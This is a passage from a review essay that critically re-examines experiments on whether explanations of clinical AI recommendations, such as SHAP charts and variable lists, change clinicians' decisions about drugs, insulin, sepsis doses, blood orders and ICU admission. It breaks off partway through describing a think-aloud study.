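The observed difference of 0.036 is about one standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly three experiments out of ten. The 95% interval for the explanation effect runs from about −0.10 to +0.03. An exact test would account for the same clinicians answering in both conditions, which could shift these figures somewhat but would probably not change the conclusion.

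Each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation with a list, so the 0.262 is based on at most 220 answers. If about eight clinicians had picked one of the best drugs instead of one of the worst, the gap would disappear.

The placebo, a sentence about diagnosis codes, also shows roughly how much the scores vary. When the recommendation was correct, adding this sentence lowered the score by 0.037, from 0.394 to 0.357. That change is as large as the effect of the list when the recommendation was wrong, and it is based on about twice as many answers, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the sentence made clinicians reject good advice.

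The study was also too small to settle the matter. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that 200 participants would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but the list's effect when the advice was wrong was only about 0.1. Detecting an effect that small would probably take more than a thousand clinicians.

The data are more informative about whether the list protected clinicians. Even a gain of 0.03, the favourable end of the interval, would have undone only about half of the harm from the wrong recommendation. A large protective effect therefore looks unlikely, at least for lists of this kind.

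When the advice was wrong, scores were highest with the prescribing rules, the closest thing in the experiment to a clinical explanation. They were 0.065 higher than with the list of factors. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the list did worse because it contained less information. But by the same rough arithmetic, this gap also falls just short of statistical significance, even before any correction for multiple comparisons. The result is a good reason to test clinical explanations in a larger experiment.

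Clinicians rated the wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful than the correct ones (3.40 vs. 3.52 out of 5). Their confidence in their own choices did not differ reliably between wrong recommendations (3.62) and the control condition (3.67). Among the wrong recommendations, they rated those with the list of factors most helpful (3.48), although their choices were worst with these. The differences in these ratings between forms of explanation weren't significant either.

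### The claim that explanations increase over-reliance

Jacobs and colleagues write that explanations "can exacerbate issues of overreliance", now a common claim about clinical AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) states that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI even when it is wrong. It describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure, and a biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The paper gives no figure for the same AI without explanations, so a reader can't tell how much of the loss came from the explanations and how much from the bad advice.

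*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper about people who defer to chatbots' written reasoning, gives a more careful version of this claim. According to the paper, almost every type of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give to advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect. The antidepressant results also showed no improvement in clinicians' judgement of the advice. They are weaker evidence that explanations influenced clinicians at all, since none of the three kinds reliably changed the scores in either direction.

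The accuracy score also can't establish that explanations make clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice, because it falls whenever a clinician picks a worse drug, whether or not that drug was recommended. To show this, researchers would have to report how often clinicians chose the top-ranked drug when it was wrong, with and without the explanation.

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, used a design that allows this kind of comparison. They gave clinical scenarios to 41 medical practitioners who often use decision support. Lu, in *Clinical decision support*, describes the task as a mock-up of a familiar prescribing tool. Participants opened a prescription, saw the patient's profile and the AI's recommendation to accept or reject it, and then confirmed or rejected it themselves. Some recommendations were correct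 and some were not. They came without an explanation or with one of four kinds:

- a local explanation, which gives the reasons for this case (SHAP values belong here)
- an example-based explanation, which points to similar cases
- a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to be different for the recommendation to change
- a global explanation, which describes how the model works in general

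According to the published highlights of *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, explanations in general can introduce over-reliance. The study makes the comparison needed to support this conclusion, but it is small, with 41 participants and five forms of recommendation. A high rate of agreement is even weaker evidence that explanations cause over-reliance, because it doesn't show what clinicians would have done without the explanation. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, for example, the ten clinicians mostly went along with hospitalisation predictions even when these were wrong.

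### Clinicians who knew machine learning

The largest differences Jacobs and colleagues found were between clinicians with different levels of self-reported familiarity with machine learning. Those who were "not at all familiar" with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were "extremely familiar". More familiar clinicians also tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.19) and slightly more confident (0.13), and to rate the recommendations as more useful (0.32) even though they chose the recommended drug less often.

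One explanation is that people who know machine learning also know that models fail, and distrust them. In this experiment that distrust would make their decisions worse, because two in three recommendations were correct. But distrust doesn't explain why the same people rated the recommendations as more useful.

The 5% is also suspiciously low. The experts had scored 24 drugs, so somebody picking one at random would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Clinicians who ignored the recommendations but knew the field should have matched them more often, because the correct recommendations were the experts' top choices. Some of the 45 participants who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning may not have been answering carefully, a known risk when researchers recruit online and pay for completion. If so, the finding on familiarity is partly an artefact of careless answers,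 which would also have made any real effect of the explanations harder to detect.

### Insulin doses with and without reasons

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested a system that suggests insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians, four with one to three years of experience and four with more, set doses for the same 40 cases three times, at least a week apart: first without AI, then with the suggested dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The researchers didn't tell them that the cases were the same. Three specialists agreed on a reference dose for each case.

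| | No AI | Suggested dose alone | Dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The suggested dose alone didn't reduce the error significantly compared with no AI, but the dose with an explanation did. He and colleagues take this to mean that plain suggestions contribute little and that explanations may, in some settings, be indispensable. But they also report that the explained dose and the dose alone didn't differ significantly. The error fell by 0.13 units when clinicians got the suggested dose and by another 0.12 when they also got the explanation, so the estimated benefits of the plain dose and the explanation were about the same.

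Even the 0.12 is hard to interpret because everyone saw the explained dose last, on a third pass through the same cases, and practice alone could produce a steady improvement of this kind. He and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order may have had minor effects. A better design would show half of the clinicians the explained version before the plain one, or give each clinician different cases in each round.

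The study's other measure was the share of doses that changed in the same direction as the experts' and came within 20% of them. This share was 81.9% when clinicians saw only the recommended dose and 84.8% when they also saw the explanation. The gain was significant among junior clinicians. Senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed, but the explanation made them significantly more confident than the dose alone did, which is a poor result for a safety tool.

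Each case in the experiment had a right answer, but no recommendations were deliberately wrong. The model's typical error in testing was about one unit, so some of its suggestions must have been noticeably off, but the results average over good and bad suggestions. An explanation that made clinicians accept both kinds more readily could lower the average error as long as most suggestions were good.

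The explanation uses a relative of SHAP called the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index, which lists the joint effect of two variables separately instead of dividing it between them. For the sepsis patient whose risk rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the index assigns 0.10 to lactate, 0.05 to respiratory rate and 0.15 to their combination. A doctor can then see that half of the rise comes from the two together, but the list is longer. The insulin system showed the ten most important items.

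He and colleagues then changed these explanations to fit medical knowledge. The method estimates the shares by fitting a formula, much as Kernel SHAP does, and they added a penalty to this fit for every share that broke a rule three specialists had helped write. One patient's insulin dose before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3, and their blood sugar after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination was a reason to lower the next dose, which makes no medical sense. With the penalty, it became a reason to raise the dose.

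Three endocrinologists who didn't know which version they were reading judged 52.5% of the items in the original explanations correct in variable, direction and size, and 74.3% of those in the revised ones. But the rules apply only to the explanation, not to the model that sets the dose. If the original explanation described the model inaccurately, the penalty corrected a mistake. If the model really did lower the insulin dose when blood sugar rose, the penalty hid a fault that a doctor would have wanted to see, because it makes the explanation agree with medical opinion even when the model's behavior is inconsistent with it.

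In the last part of the study, He and colleagues shuffled the variables and their contributions in ten cases so that the list made no medical sense, and showed it beside the suggested dose without warning the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians did worst. This suggests that clinicians read the content. In the antidepressant experiment, by contrast, a placebo left scores about the same as a real list did. But He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so the result doesn't show whether the nonsense changed the doses or only made doctors less confident, which would be a reasonable response.

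Studies with medical images have tested the same question. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates one of them as having a low risk of bias. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate unaided, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a heatmap.

### Low blood oxygen during surgery

Before most of these experiments, Scott Lundberg, who had introduced SHAP with Su-In Lee, tested a display of this kind on practising doctors. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a system built from the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. Prescience predicts hypoxaemia, a dangerous drop in blood oxygen, either at any point in an operation or within the next five minutes.

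Prescience gives the risk as a multiple of the normal odds and shows which variables contributed to it. In the published example, a normal pulse multiplies the odds by 0.75, a low tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath) by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and all other factors together by 1.2, which makes the odds 2.4 times normal. The effects multiply because the system calculates SHAP values in log-odds, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers.

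Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded operations to five anaesthetists, who estimated the risk in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. The researchers compared these estimates with what happened to the patients, which is a more reliable standard than a panel's opinion. Each anaesthetist had help from Prescience with about half of the cases and worked alone on the rest. Nobody saw the same case twice, so the study avoids the practice effect that is a problem in the insulin study. The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a person gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with hypoxaemia than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

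| | Before surgery | During surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthetists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The gains were large and highly significant, although the significance test treated the cases as the sample and there were only five anaesthetists. But the design can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, because the anaesthetists got either both or neither. The prediction alone could account for the whole improvement, since anyone who copied it would have scored 0.83 and 0.81.

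In the table, anaesthetists using Prescience did slightly worse than Prescience alone. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that when the doctors moved away from its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The doctors could see the reasons for each estimate, so this hints that the reasons didn't help them pick out bad predictions, since their changes should then have improved on the system. They might have made even worse changes without the explanations, but testing that would require a condition in which doctors saw only the predictions, which the study lacked.

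Anaesthetists constantly step in to keep oxygen up, so a low predicted risk may simply mean that doctors usually act in time, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. Lundberg and colleagues argue that a clear explanation lets an anaesthetist notice when a prediction depends on the anaesthetist's own actions, but their experiment didn't test this. One of their findings shows how such a prediction might arise. The predicted risk of low blood oxygen rose when patients were getting a high concentration of oxygen, which may be because doctors turn the oxygen up for patients who are already in trouble. A chart that lists high oxygen as a cause for concern would look absurd to an anaesthetist, but a careful one could work out why it is there.

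Some information that clinicians consider important would also not appear in any chart. Before the test, four anaesthetists listed the factors they considered most important. For predictions before surgery, lung disease ranked second and asthma fourth. Neither had much influence in the model, because the records captured them poorly.

Lundberg and colleagues estimated that if doctors now anticipate 15% of these events, Prescience could help them anticipate 30%, or about 2.4 million more a year in the United States. They also called for trials during live operations. Nine years later, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) write in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that SHAP is the dominant explanation method in the field and that the prediction models are still largely unused at the bedside.

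Comparing clinicians alone with clinicians who have a complete system is still common. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 86 compared people working alone with people working with AI. Such a comparison can help a hospital decide whether to buy a system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. Explanations or displays of uncertainty featured prominently in 53 of the studies. Researchers reported in 38 of these that such displays made the system easier to interpret and improved diagnosis, and in 22 that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or encouraging over-reliance. The two groups overlap. Strong and colleagues counted what each study reported and didn't grade the quality of the designs, so the larger number isn't evidence that explanations usually help.

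## Experiments on how far explanations move a decision

Jacobs and colleagues could count errors because experts had rated every drug. Many hospital decisions have no such ratings, but researchers can still measure how far a recommendation moves the decision and whether adding an explanation moves it further.

### Sepsis doses with and without reasons

Nagendran and colleagues showed sepsis patients on a computer screen to 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. For each patient, the doctor chose a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. After four practice cases, every doctor saw 12 patients from a set of 24, spread over four conditions:

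- the patient's data only (the control condition)
- the data and a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and the AI Clinician's suggested doses (the recommendation alone)
- the data, the suggested doses and an explanation

The chart of other doctors' doses tested whether doctors respond to AI advice in particular or to any extra information. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could compare doses for one patient across conditions. The average shifts from the control condition were as follows:

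| What doctors saw | Shift in fluid (ml/hr) | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Recommendation alone | 90 | 0.05 |
| Recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The suggested doses changed what doctors prescribed, but the explanation added almost nothing. It lowered the prescribed fluid by 5 ml/hr, and its effect on vasopressor was zero to two decimal places.

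These shifts are absolute, so 50 ml/hr more and 50 ml/hr less both count as 50. The advice was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than what doctors would have done, and the two would otherwise cancel out. But using absolute values also inflates every figure in the table, because two groups of doctors will choose somewhat different doses for the same patient by chance, and each difference adds to the shift. The 70 ml/hr for other doctors' doses was statistically indistinguishable from no effect (p = 0.872), so a good part of the 90 ml/hr may be ordinary disagreement between doctors. An absolute shift also doesn't show whether the doctors moved towards the advice.

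Extra information of any kind also changed how much the doctors' doses varied. The doses became more spread out when the suggested dose was higher than the control group's average and more alike when it was lower, so a hospital can't count on an AI system to make treatment more uniform. Perhaps some doctors follow advice to give more while others refuse, whereas doctors who follow advice to give less end up close together because nobody can give less than zero.

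The explanation in this experiment was built differently from a SHAP chart, which affects what the result means. The AI Clinician assigns each patient to whichever of its 750 groups has average values closest to the patient's own, and suggests that group's dose. To explain the suggestion, the researchers ranked the patient's more than 40 variables by how close each was to the group's average and showed the top five. If a patient's sodium and temperature matched the average almost exactly but the lactate was far above it, the list would include sodium and temperature but omit lactate, the value that would worry a doctor.

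The list gave a reason for putting the patient in the group but not for the group's dose. It also wasn't an attribution in the strict sense, because it didn't assign each item a share of the recommendation. The experiment is good evidence that this particular list did little, but much weaker evidence about SHAP.

Several doctors commented afterwards that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox in this, because a model is valuable partly for finding patterns that doctors miss, but an explanation based on such patterns probably won't persuade doctors who judge it by the physiology they know. That may be true of some models, but the ranking rule is a simpler reason for the odd lists here, because it favours whatever is most typical about a patient.

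The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 (1.97 among senior doctors and 2.22 among the others). The ratings didn't correlate with how close a doctor's dose came to the explained recommendation. Enthusiasm for AI, measured before the experiment, had almost no relationship with that closeness either. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that self-reports are a valid way to judge explanations. This seems right if "useful" means "persuasive". But a doctor who found an explanation useful because it gave a good reason to ignore the advice would rate it highly and stay far from the suggested dose. The experiment can't separate such doctors from those who misjudged their own behaviour.

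### Blood for an operation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found a much larger response. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products for patients about to have surgery. They made decisions about vignettes before and after seeing a recommendation, which came alone, with a SHAP explanation, or with both a SHAP explanation and a clinical explanation. Each of these three forms had six vignettes. Each clinician evidently used all three, since the statistical tests treat them as repeated measurements of the same people, and the researchers varied the order.

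The study measured weight of advice, and its supplementary tables give the averages by seniority and by department. The size of each group can be worked out from these averages, and the overall figures in the last row can then be calculated to within about 0.01.

| Group | Recommendation alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (11) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
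| Fellows (9) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (43) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Medical departments (24) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Surgical departments (20) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency departments (14) | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Other departments (5) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| All (63) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

If a doctor plans to order 2 units of blood and the system advises 4, then at these average weights the doctor would settle on 3.0 units after seeing only the recommendation, 3.2 after also seeing the SHAP values, and about 3.5 after seeing both and the clinical explanation. Even the recommendation alone had more influence than advice usually has on people outside medicine.

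The explanation effect of SHAP was therefore about +0.11. The spread of the scores implies a standard error of roughly 0.06 if the two sets of answers are independent, so the effect is about two standard errors from zero. It is probably real, but its true size could be half as large or nearly twice as large. Adding the clinical explanation added another 0.12, and the study's main conclusion is that clinicians accepted advice more readily with the clinical explanation than with either of the other forms.

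Faculty, the most senior group, gave the recommendation alone the least weight (0.34), but their weight then rose the most, reaching the same 0.73 as the residents'. Senior doctors seem to have wanted a reason before changing their decisions and to have accepted one when they got it, but there were only 11 of them. In surgical departments, the SHAP explanation made practically no difference, and the rise from 0.48 to 0.58 across all three forms was not statistically significant (p = 0.670). Surgeons may already have a firm idea of how much their own patients bleed, and so give less weight to a model's reasons. The 20 people in this group may also have happened to respond less, and the published tests don't compare departments with one another.

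Clinicians always saw the clinical explanation together with the SHAP explanation, so the experiment didn't test whether the text would work without the chart. The text alone might have raised the weight of advice to 0.73, or the two might work only in combination, with the text explaining what the chart means. Testing this would require a fourth form that gives the recommendation with a clinical explanation and no SHAP values. A longer display might also persuade simply because it looks more thorough.

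### Acceptance and judgement

The blood experiment measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which depends on whether the advice was good. The weight of advice could have risen from 0.50 to 0.73 because clinicians understood the recommendations better, or because they became more willing to accept anything that came with a fluent medical explanation. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to report the weight of advice separately for correct and wrong recommendations.

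*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) did include wrong predictions. Seventeen clinicians, including six physicians and seven nurses or paramedics, judged three patients with each of two screens, and the sepsis model's prediction was wrong for one of the three. One screen, which resembled the fullest display in the blood experiment, combined a fixed summary of the most important variables with a text interpreting them clinically. The other let clinicians explore the model interactively.

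The clinicians moved towards the prediction whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong, by as much as 40 percentage points when the interactive screen showed a false alarm. Four of the 17 showed automation bias (deferring to the model's mistake) with the fixed summary, and five did with the interactive screen. Average accuracy was almost the same for both, at 72.5% and 74.5%. Fredriksdotter and colleagues point out that the harm from wrong predictions is hidden in these averages because most of the predictions were correct.

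Of the clinicians with experience in intensive care, 86% resisted the wrong prediction with either screen. Among the less experienced, half resisted it with the fixed summary and only 20% with the interactive screen. That drop amounts to about three people, so the comparison between the screens is unreliable. The experiment also had no condition with the recommendation alone, and the same clinicians might have followed the wrong predictions just as often without any explanation. It does show that a clinical text beside a list of variables does not reliably stop people from following a bad prediction.

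### Movement without trust, and trust without movement

In the blood experiment, clinicians who trusted the system more also accepted more of its advice. In two other experiments, trust and behaviour did not match, and the mismatch in one was the opposite of the mismatch in the other.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, recruited healthcare workers through an online platform and analysed responses from 28 of them, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Participants read a patient's history and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the patient would soon have a heart attack. They then saw the system's prediction and gave a new estimate. Each participant did this for two patients, seeing the prediction alone for one and the prediction with an explanation for the other.

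The median weight of advice was 0 for the recommendation alone and 0.31 with the explanation (p = 0.002), so at least half of the participants didn't change their estimate when they saw only the recommendation. Yet their stated trust in the system, their intention to use it and the change in their confidence did not differ with and without the explanation. Many disliked the explanation. One doctor said it made the decision "more of a lengthy and arduous process".

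The explanation showed which diagnoses influenced the prediction, without giving numbers. The screen displayed the patient's past visits as columns of dots, one for each diagnosis, with the influential ones in blue. Yellow dots marked conditions missing from the history that would have changed the prediction. The screen also included a short written summary. The explanation could have influenced participants' decisions for a reason that has little to do with understanding the model. Participants had to point at each dot to read the diagnosis, so the summary may have drawn their attention to something they had missed in the patient's history. If so, the explanation was useful as a reminder of the patient's own data, but a shorter record might have had the same effect.

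The measure also makes the effect hard to translate into clinical terms. The system gave a yes-or-no prediction, and the researchers scored every "yes" as advice of 100%. A nurse who estimated the risk at 60% and was only reassured by the prediction would stay at 60% and get a weight of 0. Every prediction was a correct "yes", so any increase in an estimate counted as taking good advice. Panigutti and colleagues suggest studying wrong suggestions in later work.

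Laxar and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Physicians in Vienna had four hours to read the paper charts of 59 patients and estimate each one's chance of surviving if admitted to intensive care. Two screens showed them the same predetermined survival probability, based on a published scoring rule for COVID-19, but the physicians believed the screens came from two AI systems, only one of which explained its predictions. The explanation was a chart of influential factors, some real and some invented, and the researchers had generated all its values at random.

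The median weight of advice was 0.35 without this chart and 0.31 with it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.115). The researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of 0.2, so they could have missed a small effect in either direction. In February 2023, at least seven months after the last session, they asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Those who could remember gave a median of 4 out of 10 to the system without reasons and 7 to the system with reasons. The numbers in the chart were random, but they had apparently increased the physicians' trust, at least as they remembered it, without a significant change in their decisions.

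This experiment tested how doctors respond to the look of an explanation. It did not measure the effect of a real attribution, which might have contained something worth acting on. Some physicians questioned factors on the chart, and Laxar and colleagues suggest that this made them more sceptical of the advice. The chart may have impressed some physicians and put others off, with the two reactions cancelling out.

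The median weight also doesn't show that the physicians tended either to dismiss the advice or to move about halfway toward it. They left their estimate unchanged in 30% of cases, and the median weight in the rest was 0.5. The averages in the blood experiment had a wide spread, so they could hide a similar split. If the clinicians there had always either ignored the advice or adopted it completely, the rise from 0.50 to 0.61 with SHAP would mean that they switched from ignoring it to adopting it in about one decision in nine.

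Advice that moves an estimate only a little can still matter to the patient. In Vienna, the advice moved the typical survival estimate by 4 percentage points, and each additional point multiplied the odds that the physician would admit the patient to intensive care by 1.16. For a patient with an even chance of admission, 4 more points would multiply the odds by 1.16⁴ ≈ 1.8 and raise the chance of admission to about 64%.

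The physicians' own ratings of how much the system influenced them correlated strongly with their actual weight of advice (r = 0.81). Self-reports were uninformative in the sepsis experiment, but there Nagendran and colleagues asked how useful the explanation had been, whereas Laxar and colleagues asked how much the software had affected the physicians' decisions. Doctors can easily notice that they changed an estimate after seeing a number, but it's much harder for them to know whether the chart next to the number made any difference, because they have to imagine what they would have done without it.

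### Why the results disagree

SHAP raised the weight of advice in the blood experiment, but the list of five variables had no effect on sepsis doses. The most obvious difference between the experiments is the display. The SHAP values and clinical text gave reasons for the recommendation itself, unlike the sepsis list, which looked wrong to several doctors.

The decisions also differed in kind. A written reason for ordering blood can point to a low haemoglobin or an operation that usually causes heavy bleeding, and a surgeon would recognise either as a reason. In sepsis, doctors disagree about what the patient's values imply for the dose, so even a perfect list of influential variables would not settle the disagreement. On the other hand, people who don't know the right answer might be easier to persuade. The heart-attack experiment offers some support for this, since participants who were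 less familiar with the task gave more weight to the recommendation alone (r = −0.58). But the sepsis doctors did take the advice into account, and it was only the reasons that they didn't use.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the experiments measured decisions. The blood experiment compared each clinician's decisions before and after the advice, while the sepsis experiment compared doses chosen by different doctors, who vary a great deal. If the AI Clinician suggested a dose 200 ml/hr away from a doctor's own choice, an explanation effect of 0.11, like the one for SHAP, would move the dose a further 22 ml/hr toward the suggestion. That is small next to the standard deviations of 60 to 86 ml/hr around the average shifts, so an effect of that size could have gone undetected in the sepsis experiment.

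However, asking for a second answer may itself change the answer. A clinician who has just decided on 2 units, sees a recommendation of 4 and is asked again may feel that the researchers expect a change. If the same clinician later sees a version with a chart and a paragraph of reasons, they can easily guess which version the researchers hope will work best. The sepsis doctors gave one answer for each patient, which is closer to ordinary practice, where nobody writes down a dose before looking at the advice. This bias doesn't always produce an explanation effect, since Laxar and colleagues also asked for two answers and found none.

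Nagendran and colleagues suggest two further reasons for their result. The recommendation alone may have moved every doctor who was willing to move, leaving no one for the explanation to influence. Or the doctors, faced with one demanding case after another, may have quickly settled into a habit of either reading the explanations or skipping them. They spent an average of 79 seconds per case with the recommendation alone and 83 seconds with the explanation, a difference too small to be reliable, so they probably didn't study the explanations for long.

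The doses don't show whether a doctor never looked at the explanation or read it and found it unconvincing. The difference matters because a better explanation might help the doctor who read it, but not the one who didn't look. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to watch doctors while they decide, as in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, an experiment with doctors treating simulated sepsis patients.

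## Clinicians observed while they decide

To observe how doctors make decisions, researchers have fitted them with eye-tracking glasses, recorded their screens, and asked them to think aloud as they work. Most of these studies concern sepsis treatment, and most have fewer than 40 participants.

### A simulated ward round

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, set up a mock intensive-care room in London with a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a large screen for the AI's advice. A researcher played the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors saw six patients with sepsis. The doctor examined the patient, prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. The screen then showed a recommended dose, and the doctor answered the same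 questions again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended dose automatically, which separates doctors who only disagree with a dose from those who consider it dangerous.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, but the doctors believed that they came from a system tested on past records. Four of each doctor's six recommendations were safe, including the first, so that doctors would begin with some trust in the system. The other two were for extremely high or low doses. One was a very large increase in vasopressor for a patient who had sepsis from infected, leaking heart valves and whose blood pressure was already raised.

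The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations. In their summary, Festor and colleagues compare this 92% with the 29% of safe recommendations that were stopped, which makes the doctors look better at telling safe from unsafe advice than they were. Doctors also asked for senior help after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the share of safe recommendations they either stopped or asked about must be between 36% and 65%.

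In 13 of the 76 trials with an unsafe dose, the doctor would have let it through. In seven of these, the doctor asked for a senior opinion, about the same rate as after unsafe advice in general (57%), so doctors who missed the danger don't seem to have been unusually unsure of themselves. Junior doctors asked for help far more often than senior ones (70% vs. 28%), which raised the share of unsafe doses they stopped or referred to 94%, about the same as the seniors' 91%. A tool of this kind may be safe for junior doctors only where a senior colleague is available.

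Stopping 29% of the safe doses may not always have been a mistake. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, which analyses part of the same experiment, reports that before doctors saw any advice, the fluid doses they prescribed differed by an average of 217 ml/hr from the group's average for the same patient. When doctors disagree this much, a dose that the researchers considered safe can still look wrong to many of them.

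The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, so the 83% probably overstates how often doctors would catch an ordinary error. The doctors' own prescriptions are less reassuring. Their weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, and their vasopressor dose changed by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Some doctors seem to have refused to let a machine give an extreme dose but still let its recommendation influence what they prescribed. A moderately wrong dose might have a similar influence without alarming anyone, but the experiment didn't include one.

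The researchers also tested pressure from a colleague. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop it. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe dose. The nurse could give only standard replies, so the experiment is weak evidence of how doctors would respond to a persuasive or more senior colleague.

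In every trial the screen showed four explanations at once, next to the recommended dose:

- a sentence on how much better the system rated this dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five variables that mattered most to the recommendation
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system during training

The five-variable display is the closest to a SHAP chart. No doctor saw a recommendation without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or hindered doctors in stopping unsafe doses. The explanations were also identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so doctors could only notice a dangerous dose from the dose itself and the patient. A real system might produce a stranger explanation for a bad dose than for a good one, but the experiment's design excluded this possibility.

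### Where the doctors looked

The glasses recorded usable data for 19 of the 38 doctors. Only about a third of those 19 were senior, compared with more than half of the whole group. The researchers counted fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a significant difference. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself.

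Clinicians fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the difference was not clear. If the two sets of trials are independent, the published confidence intervals (77 to 111 and 59 to 90) give the difference of 19 a standard error of roughly 11 and a 95% interval from about −3 to +41. The data are therefore compatible with no extra attention to the explanations and also with an increase of half. The researchers' own calculation confirmed that the sample was too small to settle the question.

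Festor and colleagues also found that doctors didn't go back to the chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more often after an unsafe recommendation, so they don't seem to have investigated what had gone wrong. They may not have needed to, because the doses were so extreme. A doctor can immediately reject a large vasopressor increase for a patient with high blood pressure, and might look for reasons only when the dose is borderline.

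To compare the four explanations fairly, the researchers divided each one's share of the doctor's gaze by its share of the doctor's view. A value of 1 means the explanation got only as much attention as expected by chance.

| Explanation | Gaze relative to chance |
|---|---|
| Influential past cases | 6.1 |
| Predicted change in risk of death | 5.3 |
| Advantage over other doses | 4.2 |
| Five most important variables | 3.3 |

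All four explanations got well over their share of attention, so the doctors did look at them. The list of important variables got the least. It may have interested the doctors less, but it was also mainly a graphic, while the past cases were text, which takes longer to read. The researchers moved the explanations around the screen between trials, so position doesn't explain why some got more attention than others.

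The doctors' opinions don't help decide between these readings. After the experiment they rated explanations in general at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but gave the past cases 1.4, the lowest rating, although these had received the most gaze for their size. Across doctors, the number of fixations on an explanation didn't correlate with its rated usefulness for any of the four types. Gaze is good evidence that a doctor saw an explanation but poor evidence of what the doctor thought of it, because long looks can come from interest or from difficulty. A doctor who spends ten seconds working out what a past case has to do with the current patient may well conclude that it was useless.

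The glasses also recorded blinking, because people tend to blink less when they concentrate. The doctors blinked 12 times a minute when looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin, and 24 when looking at the AI screen and its explanations. They may have put more effort into the patient's data than into the advice, but they had already chosen a dose by the time the advice appeared, so the harder part of the work was over.

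### Thinking aloud about SHAP charts

The 24 clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* all worked in intensive care. Fifteen were attending physicians (the most senior grade), three were fellows still in training, and six were advanced practice providers, who are not physicians but also make treatment decisions. Over video calls, they thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients from an anonymised hospital database. They received advice from a retrained version of the AI Clinician, the model the London group used for its vignette experiment. For each patient, they chose whether to start or increase fluids and vasopressors, reduce or stop them, or leave them unchanged.

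Each clinician saw four displays, always in the same order:

- the patient's data with no AI
- the AI's recommendation in words
- the recommendation and a SHAP chart of five variables
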